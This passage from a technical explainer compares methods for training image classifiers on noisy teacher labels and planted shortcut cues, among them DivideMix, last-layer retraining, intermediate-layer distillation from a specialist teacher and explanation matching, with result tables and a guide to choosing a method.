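3. Discard the labels of the high-loss group and let the networks guess new ones.
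4. Train each network on both groups, using the division made by the other network.

The method assumes that networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-Easy, where the correct label gives the position of a pink pixel and the wrong label names the object in the photograph. They also fitted a linear model to each network's features using clean labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

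| Network | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | DivideMix | Linear model on DivideMix features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 25% | 96.8 | 99.96 | 100 |
| Convolutional | 50% | 68.1 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| Convolutional | 75% | 27.0 | 10.5 | 15.0 |
| Plain | 50% | 90.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Plain | 75% | 60.2 | 45.6 | 100 |

DivideMix almost completely restored the convolutional network's accuracy when half the labels were wrong, but lowered it when three-quarters were. A network that always predicted the object's class would be about 10% accurate, because there are ten classes and the pixel's position is unrelated to the object.

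The likely reason is that DivideMix strengthens whichever rule the network fits first. When half the labels are wrong, a student that follows the pixel matches 55% of them (half, plus a tenth of the other half by coincidence), and so does one that names every object correctly. But the pixel's position is easier to learn without error than the names of objects, so it has a slight advantage. Once the network favours position, the labels that name objects have a high loss and DivideMix discards them.

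When three-quarters of the labels are wrong, a network that names the object matches 77.5% of all the labels, while one that follows the pixel matches only 32.5%. The wrong labels have the lower loss, so DivideMix keeps them and replaces the correct ones with the network's predictions. The switch to keeping wrong labels must happen at an error rate between 50% and 75%, but Li and colleagues tested no rates between those two.

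The division can also be unstable. With DivideMix, the plain network did no better than guessing at 50% *random* errors, but reached 99.99% accuracy at 80%. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2021) reports a similar problem under heavy noise, where a related method sometimes rated more than 95% of the labels as more likely to be clean than wrong.

DivideMix can fail even though a useful teacher rarely gets half of its labels wrong, because a teacher with a low overall error rate can still mislabel every input of some kind, such as moons at the top right. As with confident learning, the outcome then depends on the network. DivideMix will keep these wrong labels if a fully connected student fits them easily, but is more likely to discard them if the student is convolutional. The method would then help the student that was already less likely to copy the teacher.

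### Retraining the last layer on gold labels

A network's last layer turns its internal features into an answer. If a student has useful features but combines them badly, replacing this layer may be enough. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting, trains the whole network as usual, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.

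If the held-out set has gold labels, the new layer is not trained on the teacher's mistakes. When the student confidently disagrees with a gold label, the student is usually wrong, an assumption that fails in JTT.

The balance of the held-out set matters as much as the retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why the method sometimes seemed to help even without a balanced set. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 1:20 to 1:1 in both the training and held-out data, with the total amount of data fixed. Retraining generally beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Perfect balance was not always best, as worst-group accuracy on a dataset of sentence pairs fell when the groups approached equal size.

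Rare combinations limit how large a balanced set can be. Only 56 of the Waterbirds training pictures show a water bird on land, so a fully balanced subset can contain at most 224 pictures. If the cue is known, software can find the inputs that carry it before experts label anything. In the star-and-moon task, experts could label extra pictures that have a shape at the top right and skip most of the rest.

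Retraining the last layer on silver labels gives no such protection. One version, automatic feature reweighting, weights each held-out item by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the student gives to the item's label. Suppose γ is 4 and the student gives the right answer a probability of 90% on two items, one labelled correctly and the other incorrectly. The mislabelled item gets about 25 times as much weight. In tests by Jo and colleagues, the method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% with correct labels to 52.9% with 30% of labels flipped.

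Gold labels can't restore features that the student never learned or has lost. Hill and colleagues note that the method depends on the network having learned the correct features as well as the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that networks differ in how well they do this. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, they changed 80% of the labels to the next class on the list. A ResNet-18 trained with DivideMix was right only 0.2% of the time, but a linear model fitted to its features with clean labels reached 76.1%. For a plain network, the same step raised accuracy only from 1.3% to 11.9%.

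The wrong labels on CIFAR-100 depended on the same features as the right ones, as in the theorem on shared features, whereas those on CIFAR-Easy favoured a different feature. With 75% of the CIFAR-Easy labels wrong, the linear model reached 15% accuracy on the convolutional network's features, compared with 100% on the plain network's. Last-layer retraining therefore works well when the teacher confuses similar classes, but it is riskier when the teacher's errors lead the student to a different cue, especially one that suits the student's architecture.

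### Matching a specialist teacher's intermediate layers

When the features themselves are damaged, the correction has to reach deeper into the network. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used a second teacher trained on cleaner data for this:

1. Set aside 20% of the training data, free of the cue, and train a specialist teacher on it.
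2. Attach small classifiers, called probes, to the intermediate layers of the specialist and the student. Each probe predicts the answer from the features at that depth.
3. Train the student on the other 80%, which contains the cue. Penalise it for disagreeing with the labels, and also for any difference between its probes' predictions and the specialist's.

The full loss is

cross-entropy with the labels + Σᵢ D(student's probe i ‖ specialist's probe i)

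where D is the KL divergence. The sum also includes the final output.

The researchers planted cues in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. One cue was faint noise across the picture, another was a small square in a fixed place, and a third was a square that moved from picture to picture. Each cue matched the diagnosis perfectly in training but appeared equally often with and without the disease in the test. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients.

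| How the ResNet-18 student learned | Noise | Fixed square | Moving square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the cue | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 |
| Matching only the specialist's final output | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.684 |
| Matching five intermediate layers as well | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.762 |
| Ordinary training without the cue | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 |

Matching only the final output removed about half of the damage from the fixed square and two-thirds from the moving one. Matching intermediate layers as well removed almost all of the damage from both. A student can reach the specialist's answer by using the cue, because the two coincide throughout its training data. Relying on the cue is harder when the student must also match the specialist's predictions at several depths.

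Boland and colleagues also compared their specialist method with JTT and Group DRO on X-rays where a fixed square matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They measured the gap in detection rate between sick patients for whom the square was helpful and those for whom it was misleading. The gap was 9 percentage points for their method, 91 for ordinary training, 95 for JTT and 98 for Group DRO. They did not tune JTT or Group DRO to the X-rays, so the comparison is harsh on both, but it does show that these methods can fail even when every label is right.

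The specialist's own data don't have to be perfectly clean if the cue is hard to learn. In another test, the cue appeared in 5%, 10% or 15% of the specialist's positive examples and in none of its negatives. With the moving square, the student performed about as well as one trained without the cue, even at 15%. With the noise and the fixed square, it already performed noticeably worse at 5%. The researchers link this to the cue's availability, since a network can extract a fixed square or uniform noise more easily than a moving square. A developer preparing clean data should therefore first remove the cues that a network learns most easily.

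The student relied less on the cue when the specialist was trained on more clean data. For skin lesions, a specialist trained on only 56 pictures substantially reduced this reliance, and one trained on 20% of the data reduced it further.

In all these experiments the diagnoses were correct. With silver labels, the cross-entropy term would pull the student towards the first teacher's mistakes while the specialist pulled it away, so the developer would probably have to give the silver labels less weight. The specialist also needs gold labels, but the developer may not need to identify the cue, because a random sample with gold labels does not contain the first teacher's errors. It also makes sense to test the specialist alone, because if it beats the student on gold labels, the silver labels are doing more harm than good.

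### Matching explanations instead of labels

A student can also learn which parts of an input influenced a teacher's answer. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, compute a heatmap for the teacher and one for the student, showing how much each pixel contributed to the score for a class. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. If T and S are the two heatmaps, the training loss is

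‖T − S‖₁ / √(‖T‖₁ × ‖S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The researchers average this over several resolutions, because fine details of a heatmap are noisy. Half of the time they explain the teacher's preferred class, and otherwise a class it rejected.

This loss doesn't use the dataset's own labels, so errors in them can't directly mislead the student. But the method needs an unbiased teacher that explains its answers.

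The experiments used three sets of pictures in which a planted cue matched the class in every training example. Each digit had its own colour in the first set, each of two dog breeds wore its own kind of tie in the second, and each kind of object had its own type of background in the third. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test pictures where the cue pointed to the wrong class.

| Training method | Coloured digits | Dogs with ties | Objects on backgrounds |
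|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2 | 62.4 | 9.8 |
| Matching the teacher's output | 87.3 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| Matching the teacher's features | 85.1 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Matching the teacher's explanations | 98.3 | 77.2 | 69.2 |
| Teacher | 98.7 | 96.0 | 71.4 |

Explanations worked clearly better than outputs on two of the three tasks. On the third, the dogs, they led by only two points, and the student was still 19 points behind its teacher.

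In the background experiment, the researchers created the unbiased teacher by replacing the background in its pictures with random noise, which hid the cue. They gave the student the original pictures.

Hiding the cue could also help when some training labels are wrong. If a developer centred every shape in the star-and-moon pictures, a new teacher could not learn the position rule. Most moon pictures would have the correct label and some would have the label "star", but nothing in the pictures would distinguish the two groups, so the teacher's best rule would be to call every moon a moon. This works only if software can remove the cue without removing the evidence for the right answer.

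### Whether a debiased teacher helps another architecture

The specialist method worked when the specialist and the student had different convolutional architectures. Boland and colleagues used the simpler AlexNet to teach a ResNet-18. On the X-rays with a fixed square, the student's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training and 0.747 with a ResNet-18 specialist. A DenseNet-121 taught by a ResNet-18 reached 0.69, compared with 0.52 after ordinary training. Small specialists are useful in practice because a large network can overfit a small set of clean data.

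Matching explanations gave less consistent results. A ResNet-34 passed almost all of its resistance to the colour cue on to a ResNet-18. In the dog experiment, a ResNet-18 learned from the image network of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, but remained 19 points behind. The gap may reflect the small dataset and the student's size as well as the difference in design.

All of these teachers and students were convolutional networks. Boland and colleagues expect their approach to work with transformers too, because it compares predictions, which any network can produce, rather than features. Testing this would require training convolutional and transformer specialists and students on labels that contain a real teacher's errors.

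### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on how many gold labels are available and what is known about the cue. The quantities in this table are rough, since the number of labels needed depends on the task and on how often the cue disagrees with the right answer. In every case, some gold labels have to be kept out of training and model selection for the final test.

| Gold labels | Cue known | Cue unknown |
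|---|---|---|
| None | Remove the cue from the inputs if possible. Otherwise, train against a cue-only model. Neither result can be trusted until gold labels are available to test it. | Obtain gold labels before choosing a method. Avoid JTT, and don't rely on DivideMix. |
| A few hundred | Choose items on which the cue and the right answer often disagree, and retrain the last layer on them. | Retrain the last layer of several candidate students on a random sample, and keep the one that does best on separate gold labels. |
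| A few thousand | Reweight the silver items against a clean reference set, or use Group DRO with gold labels only. If the features are damaged, train a specialist and match its intermediate layers. | Train a specialist on the gold labels and match its intermediate layers. Compare the student with the specialist itself. |
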